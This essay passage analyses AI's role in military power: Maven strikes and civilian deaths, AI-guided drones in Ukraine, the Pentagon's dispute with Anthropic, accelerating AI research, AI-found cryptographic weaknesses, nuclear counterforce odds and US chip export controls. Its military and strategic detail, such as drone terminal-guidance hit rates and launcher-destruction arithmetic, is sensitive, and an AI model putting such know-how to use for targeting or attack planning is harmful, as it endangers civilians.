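AI might also make strikes more accurate, which would matter politically even if it did not decide the war. One of the few studies from outside the military to look for this effect is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), written for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths in war. It compared the two years before American special forces began using Maven in Somalia, in December 2017, with the two years after.

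The number of strikes attributed to American forces rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). Most of the increase in deaths came from the additional strikes. At the earlier rate of 39 deaths per hundred strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a rise in that rate to 52 per hundred. The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians also rose, from about one in seven to more than one in five.

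The comparison cannot show that Maven caused any of this. In 2017 the Trump administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that no civilian would be harmed by strikes in parts of Somalia, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve them. Both changes would probably have increased strikes and deaths even without AI. The Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI, so Shabibi could not compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. The first Maven models were also crude, correctly detecting objects in unfamiliar terrain less than 30 percent of the time, according to Manson.

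Still, there is no sign that early Maven made strikes much safer for civilians, though one might expect some if it had. A case from Syria suggests how AI can add to the harm. During the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor said the people in it were farm workers going home, and that two of his friends died. The American military rejected his claim. Maven's computer vision succeeded in finding the vehicle, but detecting a vehicle doesn't establish whether its passengers are a threat.

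### Small chips over Ukraine

Both sides in the war in Ukraine use AI on a significant scale, though neither owns much of the world's compute. Ukraine's defence ministry announced in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones that year, up from more than 1.5 million in 2024. A pilot steers each drone using its camera, and a typical one costs a few hundred dollars.

Jamming often cuts the radio link between pilot and drone in the last few hundred metres, as the drone dives. If the drone carries a small processor, the pilot can lock onto a vehicle while the link still works, and the software then follows the vehicle's image and steers the drone by itself. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Kateryna Bondar (2025) estimates that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent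 to around 70–80 percent. At those rates, an army would need fewer than two drones for each hit instead of five to ten.

The drones use very little computing power. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small computer for drones and robots, performs about 33 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 1.7 percent of what an H100 does. If all 4.5 million drones carried one, their combined computing power would equal about 75,000 H100s, less than Huawei has in its Horinger data centre. In fact, far fewer do, and many use much cheaper boards or none.

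Training the software takes only modest data centres, because a model that recognizes tanks is far smaller than one that writes programs. Battlefield footage is scarcer than computing power. Reuters reported in *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models* (2024) that one Ukrainian system had gathered two million hours of it. Having more chips does not give a country such footage, though it can sometimes get it from an ally.

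Russia has answered with similar drones and with a cruder solution that both armies have used since 2024, a drone controlled through a thin glass fibre that it unwinds behind it. Jamming has no effect on these drones, and they need no AI. Both countries also depend heavily on Chinese motors, batteries and other parts. A country trying to cut off this kind of military power would achieve more by withholding the magnets used in motors than by withholding AI chips such as H100s.

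AI compute could still become more important to the drone war. Coordinating thousands of drones, planning routes around air defences or designing new drones every few weeks would all use larger AI models in data centres. For now, the advantage goes to whichever side can build millions of drones and change them faster than the enemy adapts. That looks more like the naval power Kennedy describes, which depended on shipyards and credit, than a contest between stocks of chips.

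### Why armies are slow to absorb AI

The first wars fought with AI may not show its full military effect. In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that a general-purpose technology, unlike a new weapon such as the aircraft carrier, has broad and delayed effects on armed forces, many of which arrive indirectly through a more productive economy. Electricity, their main case, gave armies better communications and searchlights, and it also powered the factories that made their arms. They expect the largest benefits to go to militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the same technology.

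On this view Maven is an early and fairly narrow use of AI, and a defender of compute could reply to Feldstein and Arquilla that judging AI's military value by it is like judging electricity's by the searchlight. But if so, the military value of chips would depend on the same slow spread through the economy that has yet to show in productivity figures, and a country that owns chips but uses them badly would gain no advantage.

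Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has worked at the Pentagon, explains in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) why some armed forces adopt an innovation and others fail to, based on what it costs and how much the organization has to change to use it. Britain commissioned the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy continued to treat carriers mainly as support for its battleships, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it. For a rich country, AI software is cheap by military standards, but the organizational change is difficult because AI affects the work of analysts, lawyers, supply officers and commanders all at once.

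The Pentagon's record fits Horowitz's argument well. Nine years passed between the start of Project Maven and the Iran campaign. The department also missed its own July 2026 deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, according to Kane and Chaudhry, who argue that breadth of use matters more than fielding the most advanced system first. Stanley said in September that the time from the first public notice for a new system to permission to run it on military networks "could be 18 months", according to Defense One.

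That delay is far longer than America's lead in models. Suppose a Chinese laboratory matches an American model four months after its release, and China's army takes another six months to put the Chinese version into service. If the Pentagon needs 18 months from the release to put the American model into service, China's army will have an equivalent model eight months sooner, despite having a seventh of the chips. China's approval times are unknown, and its army may be slower than the Pentagon.

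American policy now aims to get frontier models into military use within 30 days of release. If it worked, this would solve the problem of slow adoption, but Kane and Chaudhry fear that officers will get models whose faults nobody has identified, and will either trust them too much or learn to avoid them. The Pentagon has to adopt models faster while also preventing another Minab.

### Depending on a private supplier

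In November 2024 Anthropic became the first developer of frontier models to make them available on classified American networks, through a partnership with Palantir. In 2026 the Pentagon asked it to accept "any lawful use" of Claude and drop terms restricting its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which obliges military contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results when CSIS described the dispute.

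The Pentagon had to run a war with software it was trying to get rid of. Emil Michael, its technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes a lot of work. Although the United States had the largest stock of AI chips in the world, its military had only one frontier model on those systems.

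But Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from using Claude in Iran, and the company's bargaining power was temporary. On May 1 the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to Kane and Chaudhry. Similarly, in 2018 Google left Project Maven after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place. A rich state with several capable AI companies can replace any one of them, given time, but a state that has only one, or that rents AI from a foreign company, cannot count on doing so.

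The Pentagon could protect itself further by keeping an open-weight model on its own chips, since no supplier can withdraw a file that the user already holds. Judging by the Iran figures, it would need few chips for this. Choosing a model would be harder, because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and an American alternative such as Amazon's Ergo is further behind the best closed models.

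## Could a lead in AI give one state lasting dominance?

The boldest claims about AI and power concern systems far more advanced than the targeting software the Pentagon used in Iran. If a system that advanced could invent weapons that no rival could counter, a lead in AI might give a country lasting dominance, even if AI had added little to its economy before then.

### Two levels of dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could produce "superweapons" that give a state one of two levels of dominance. "Subnuclear dominance" would let it subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, the fear of retaliation that discourages nuclear powers from attacking one another. Their examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear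 weapons, leaving them at the leading state's mercy. AI might make this possible by finding hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing a missile defence that stops every missile.

One paper compares a state that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Spaniards fought alongside many thousands of indigenous allies and smallpox killed much of the Aztec capital's population. The paper argues more convincingly that superintelligence would speed up all later military research, so its owner would not depend on any single weapon.

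Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the American government, also takes the possibility seriously. In March 2025 he gave the Senate a list of five security problems that he attributed to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of intellectual work. He put "wonder weapons" first. The Washington Times (2025) quotes him as saying that AGI "might" give the first state to have it a significant advantage through such a weapon.

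For dominance to last, a state must first keep or widen its lead in AI. The lead must then produce a military breakthrough, and the state must build and deploy the resulting weapon before rivals copy it, find a defence or strike first. If each of these three steps had an even chance once the previous one had succeeded, the whole sequence would be unlikely, at one in eight, but still probable enough that no defence ministry would ignore it.

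### Does the lead grow?

The best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones, and how much that gap matters depends on how fast models improve. The best public evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's researchers and examining the company's internal data. They concluded that on well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that Anthropic's benchmark gains over the past year roughly matched those of the previous two years combined.

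Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a follower is four months, or 4.7 points, behind. If the leader's pace then doubles to 28 points a year, the size of the gap will depend on how the follower responds.

| What the follower does | Lag after a year | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles its own pace at the same time | 2 months | 4.7 points |
| Stays four months behind | 4 months | 9.3 points |
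| Keeps improving at the old pace | 8 months | 18.7 points |

If the leader's pace of progress doubles, a follower that stays exactly four months behind ends up with twice the gap in capability, because the leader now makes eight months' worth of progress at the old pace in four months. If the follower cannot speed up at all, the gap after a year is nearly as wide as the one between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3.

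A doubling is only METR's central estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. At those rates, a fixed four-month lag would equal 6 or 14 points. METR's researchers got 1.4 when they included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

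The finding matters strategically because AI's help with research is probably the main cause of the current acceleration. METR guesses that this help accounts for perhaps 80 percent of it, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. If better AI speeds up the development of still better AI, a small lead could keep growing. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, had noted economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months, as well as significant disagreement about the subject.

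Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates how much faster the research itself must be going. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and she allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and also experiments, which need chips. If the two matter equally, then

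speed of research = √(research work × compute for experiments)

With the same compute for experiments, a two- to threefold speed-up takes 4 to 9 times as much research work. Cotra raises this to about 10 times, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each new one takes longer to find. She compares it to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. By a simple extrapolation that Cotra calls naive, this acceleration would lead to superintelligence within a year if it compounds.

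Her formula also suggests how a lead in chips could turn into a growing lead in AI. A rival with equally good researchers but a seventh of the chips would work at 1/√7 of the leader's speed, or 38 percent. If AI agents did all the research, chips would also supply the research labor, and the rival's speed would fall to a seventh, or 14 percent. The country with more compute would then improve its AI faster than its rival year after year, whereas more compute now seems to give a roughly constant lead. This is probably the strongest argument for treating chips as the decisive resource.

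The calculation leaves out copying and diminishing returns. Both help the follower, because it can copy the leader's advances and the leader runs short of easy ideas first. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Faster AI progress on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as proofs that a program can verify in seconds, may not carry over to weapons. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Checking a design for a missile shield, for example, requires building and testing a good part of it.

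Still, recent forecasts have been too cautious about speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is hard to see in released models and becomes clear only when internal models are included. A foreign government watching public releases could therefore miss a growing lead.

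### A breakthrough in code-breaking

The closest thing so far to the breakthrough the argument requires came in cryptography. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies told the American government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

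In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and another on a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Only about four months later, the American government warned about cryptography that people rely on today.

Official statements leave it unclear how dangerous the encryption flaws found by AI models are. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said on December 2 that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In its own notice the same day, the NSA called the flaws "a significant threat" to systems that guard sensitive information. These statements can both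 be true if few people can exploit the flaws yet and the systems at risk hold valuable secrets.

A government that alone knew how to break its rivals' codes could read their plans, or perhaps forge the signatures computers use to verify software. But American banks and government agencies use the same public cryptography as everyone else, so Washington had to weigh the value of keeping the secret against the risk to American systems. It chose to warn people, which also alerted foreign intelligence services that there was a weakness to find.

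Before the attack, the American standards agency NIST had already published newer methods that defend against it. These methods were designed to withstand quantum computers and use different mathematics, which the flaws do not affect. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move to them from several years away to the first half of 2027. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote in July that with this transition under way, there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", unless AI breaks all the hard problems that cryptography depends on. The attack on HAWK, which was also meant to withstand quantum computers, shows that newer designs can also be vulnerable.

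The switch will probably take longer than the American lead lasts. If a Chinese laboratory is four months behind and can make the same discoveries, it will have made them by early April 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI have only promised to finish switching after that, and many hospitals and small firms will take much longer. The two companies seem to expect foreign laboratories to catch up, since they write that "American labs are not the only research labs". The two made discoveries separately, which also suggests that others can, although their statement does not specify whether they found the same flaws.

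If the flaws affect encryption, a state that has been recording its rivals' coded messages for years could gain a lasting advantage. It could now read some of those messages, and new encryption standards can't protect messages already sent. This would be very useful to a spy agency, but it would fall far short of giving the state dominance.

AI hacking in general looks even less like a monopoly. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies feared that sophisticated attacks would become cheap, which would help weak states and criminals as well as the state leading in AI.

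### Why nuclear arsenals are hard to cancel

To gain a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or do both, which requires much more than reading the rival's messages.

Radar and light travel only a short way through seawater, so navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and a quiet submarine can hide in a vast area. AI could detect fainter patterns in the recordings, but not sounds that no sensor picked up. A "transparent ocean", as Hendrycks and colleagues call it, would probably require thousands of new sensors, ships to lay them, and years of work that a rival could watch.

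A land-based mobile launcher is a heavy truck that carries a missile. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and the attacker's missile takes half an hour to arrive, the truck can be up to 20 kilometres from where a satellite last detected it, somewhere in an area of more than 1,250 square kilometres. Roads limit where the truck can go, but tunnels and dummy trucks make it harder to find. The attacker needs to keep every truck in view and redirect its missiles in flight.

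Numbers make all this harder. Suppose a rival has 200 hidden launchers and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

Missile defence reduces the attacker's risk but does not eliminate it. If the attacker destroys 99 percent of the rival's launchers and its defences stop 90 percent of the surviving missiles, one launcher in a thousand gets a missile through, as in the last row. The attacker still has an 18 percent chance of losing at least one city, even if the rival does not launch as soon as it sees the attack coming.

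The table treats the odds of destroying each launcher as independent, but in practice they would be linked. If the AI misreads one decoy, it will misread every other decoy of the same kind. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that no state can rehearse destroying another's entire arsenal, so the leading state would only learn whether its plan worked by carrying it out. Defenders can also use decoys, move at random, disconnect their command systems from outside networks and add other ways of delivering warheads. Fearon concludes that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence.

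Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, however, argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Their argument is most persuasive for small arsenals. If a country has 20 launchers instead of 200, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one has an 82 percent chance of destroying them all. Such a country has good reason to fear AI, but it can respond by building more launchers, which does not require advanced AI.

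Fearon accepts that AGI might give a state massive economic and conventional military advantages, but he thinks even such a state could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal. His argument still allows for considerable dominance below the nuclear level, especially over the many countries with neither nuclear weapons nor an ally who would use them on their behalf.

The one precedent for a monopoly on a decisive weapon is the American monopoly on nuclear bombs, which lasted from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, twelve times as long as a four-month lead in AI. During those years, the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. The United States had few bombs at first and did not want another war. A superintelligence might give its owner more choices than a bomber fleet did, but the owner would still have to be willing to use them.

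### Which future the chips favour

In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), RAND researchers sketch eight scenarios that differ in how centralised AGI development is. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three of them. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States, and everyone else trails. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

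The scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, but they help to interpret the evidence. The evidence for "The New '90s" includes the American share of the world's chips and research by agents that only a few companies have the compute to run, while Chinese open-weight models a few months behind the frontier support "Cold War 2". Even "The New '90s" would not necessarily mean lasting dominance. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, but within about two decades it was treating China as a serious rival.

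Forecasts about which country will lead in AI can date quickly. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an earlier RAND paper, offered four scenarios: American companies lead, the American government takes over, an international consortium of governments and companies shares the work, or China surprises everyone. The experts consulted for the paper thought China was highly unlikely to produce a major advance. DeepSeek-R1 appeared fourteen months later, from a company that the "Chinese Surprise" scenario did not mention. The paper also described computing power as "widely available to companies large and small" and said that AI lacked the chokepoints of nuclear technology. If that had been right, chips could hardly have become a currency of power.

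### Rivals may act first

A state that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to act before that happened. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage any bid for a strategic monopoly, with methods ranging from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to strikes on data centres. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Large data centres are easier to find than submarines, so the chips that give a country its lead are an obvious target.

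*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the American–Chinese race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but both choose sabotage. Adding wonder weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike to the model makes the rivalry worse, while adding shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, can make cooperation possible. These results depend on the payoffs the model assumes, and no government knows the real payoffs.

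Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders think AI can do. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is a fantasy, a government that expects such a strike could attack first to prevent it. Mueller suggests that the leading state could protect its AI sites, threaten retaliation or offer reassurance, such as transparency or shared technology. Threatening retaliation does little to deter covert sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

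Two of his fellow contributors disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is to AGI, so rapid and open progress could make miscalculation less likely. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because competitors skimp on safety and security. Progress is now fast but not open. METR, which saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, said the public version understated how much the company's work was speeding up. A foreign government that believed the public version would have reacted too late, and one that assumed the company was hiding something could have greatly overestimated its lead.

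## Can a state use access to chips to bargain and coerce?

A state that fears a rival's progress in AI can refuse to sell it chips, which is a milder option than sabotaging its data centres. The United States has done this to China since October 2022. Refusing to sell chips can slow a rival down. But a state can use chips to bargain with or coerce another government only if offering to supply them, or threatening to withhold them, gets that government to do something it would not otherwise do.

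### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

An Nvidia processor can travel from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in Asia without entering the United States. Washington can still control it under the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to goods made abroad with American technology. A Taiwanese factory that uses American software or machines to make an advanced AI chip needs an American licence to send it to China, and every leading chip factory uses both. Manufacturers comply because they could otherwise lose their American machines, spare parts and software. TSMC would also lose most of its AI chip customers.

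According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), American export controls deny Chinese companies advanced AI chips, the machines to make them, and the services of foreign foundries such as TSMC. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking machines in its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A machine assembled in Malaysia, for example, can need an American licence if it contains a chip made with American tools. The bureau exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. Washington therefore depends on the Dutch government to keep ASML's best machines out of China.

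A licence requirement works only if the factory knows who its customer is. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor pieces for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. RAND blames a lack of basic checks. Huawei's 910C uses two such pieces and counts as 0.76 of an H100. With enough memory, three million pieces would make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, as much as China is likely to produce in 2026.

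### From the A100 to the H200

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. Nvidia responded with versions for China that calculated just as fast but exchanged data with one another more slowly, which kept them within the rules. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the ban to those versions. The bureau said it aimed to deny China technology for modernizing its armed forces in threatening ways. Nvidia then designed the H20, a cut-down H200 with less than a sixth of the H200's processing power. The H20 reads its memory faster than an H100, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

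The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July, but within weeks Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. On December 8 Trump approved sales of the much stronger H200, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the American government.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had presumed that it would refuse such sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) promised to judge each application case by case, with a limit of 21,000 on a chip's "total processing performance". This is the trillions of operations the chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H200's is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order, and an independent American laboratory must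 test samples. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

China's total purchases of each product also cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. Chris McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations paper, had calculated the effect of exporting three million H200s in 2026. To export that many under the cap, Nvidia would first have to sell six million in the United States, and McGuire expected it to make only 6.75 million AI chips of all kinds that year.

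### An offer that China hardly took up

Congressional records show that by the end of May 2026 the bureau had approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and list these chips as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

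Chinese import rules partly caused the delay. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries, which went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American licence was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Some may have gone to Hong Kong, which American export rules treat as part of China.

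McGuire interpreted China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get better chips. But when Washington offered the H200, Beijing still let few in. It may have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but more likely it wanted to keep the home market for Huawei and other Chinese suppliers while its AI companies used American chips abroad.

Nvidia itself then stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, at least for now, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the latest quarter, Betz reported on November 18 in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). At an assumed $20,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 120,000 chips, or about 4 to 6 percent of the computing power China had at the start of the year. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according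 to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

### The rules in late 2026

The bureau had required licences since November 2023 to ship advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. It repeated the requirement in guidance in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. But Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from foreign data centres.

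A new rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the seller knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

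The threshold for "significant" is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s, or just over four cabinets of 72 GB200 chips. Renting 10,000 H100s in Malaysia, which American rules generally allowed before November, would be about 13 times the limit. The bureau counts linked data centres together, so a company cannot avoid the rule by spreading its rentals across them. Data centres that already rent above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence.

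The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or posts to show people. The limits of this exemption may be hard to enforce, because chips used to recommend videos can be switched to training a language model the same day.

The bureau also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for American companies are exempt if the sender meets certain reporting requirements. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter licensing. In return for access to chips, these governments, unlike China's, must find out who is using them.

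Chinese models can still run on American chips for other customers. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps its competitors' models spread. For example, a Brazilian firm can use Moonshot's Kimi model in an American-owned data centre, so Moonshot gains a user without renting the chips itself.

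### Do the controls work?

McGuire argues that computing power is the only part of AI in which the United States has a clear advantage over China, which equals or surpasses it in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He thinks Huawei's small output shows that export controls are working. When he wrote in December 2025, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese counterparts, mainly because the Chinese companies could not get enough chips. Three million H200 chips shared among four of those Chinese companies would have let each build a data centre three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

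Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his allies believe that tighter controls help China become self-reliant sooner and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, sets out both positions. Before the controls, China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, so Chinese suppliers had a lot of business to gain. *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* (Hale, 2026) describes a report that found Chinese companies had benefited from the restrictions.

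McGuire has the better argument for this decade. Banning chip sales gives Huawei more customers, but the controls on machines and memory keep it from making enough chips to serve them. Huawei already has enough demand to raise its prices sharply, so losing Nvidia as a competitor cannot raise its output much in the short run. But higher profits pay for research into new machines and memory, so Nvidia's argument becomes stronger over ten or fifteen years.

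Huang's alternative has a more immediate problem, because the United States cannot keep China dependent on chips that Beijing will not let its companies buy. The H200 was a fair test of his strategy, and China took only a small share of the chips Washington offered.

Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining narrow restrictions with steady investment at home.

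In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), Jessica Liao compares Nvidia's Chinese market to Tolkien's One Ring, which was nearly impossible to take off. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spent years courting Washington, Taipei and Beijing to keep selling there. He resigned on November 12 in a scandal over his ties to an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation for supplying Chinese customers. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the department. On November 23 the department put Megaspeed on its list of restricted firms. The episode illustrates that export controls are limited because the government relies on sellers to police a trade that makes them money.

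### What tighter controls could buy

Rhodium Group compares two possible American policies. In one, Trump makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent chips through American hyperscalers. In the other, Washington enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. For each policy, the table shows the ratio of the computing power the United States would have to what Chinese companies could use, including what they rent.

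| | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. A doubling corresponds to roughly 4 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a little over three months of progress. Even the widest difference in the table for 2030, between 3 times and 17 times, corresponds to only about 10 points, or eight months.

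Chip controls do little to keep China from matching American models, but they can greatly limit how many AI agents it runs. If the US had 3 times as much computing power as China rather than 17 times, and the American total were the same, Chinese companies would have nearly six times as much to run agents on. The controls could matter more for model quality if AI begins to do most AI research, which is why Anthropic and others want them tightened now.

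Some of the computing power in the top row would be in American-owned data centres, and Washington could cut off China's access to it in a crisis. A smaller gap could therefore give the United States more leverage if Chinese companies came to rely on rented chips, so Beijing has a strong reason to prevent that reliance.

### China's answer in rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets and, in small quantities, in chipmaking. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, China has about 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires and supplies more than 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials. Several other countries have the ores, so the main bottleneck is refining.

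In April 2025, days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Some Western carmakers soon had to stop production for lack of magnets. When Washington agreed that summer to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the trade deal on magnets. The administration had other reasons, including Nvidia's lobbying, but Lutnick's remark is good evidence that China's restrictions on magnets helped loosen American controls on chips.

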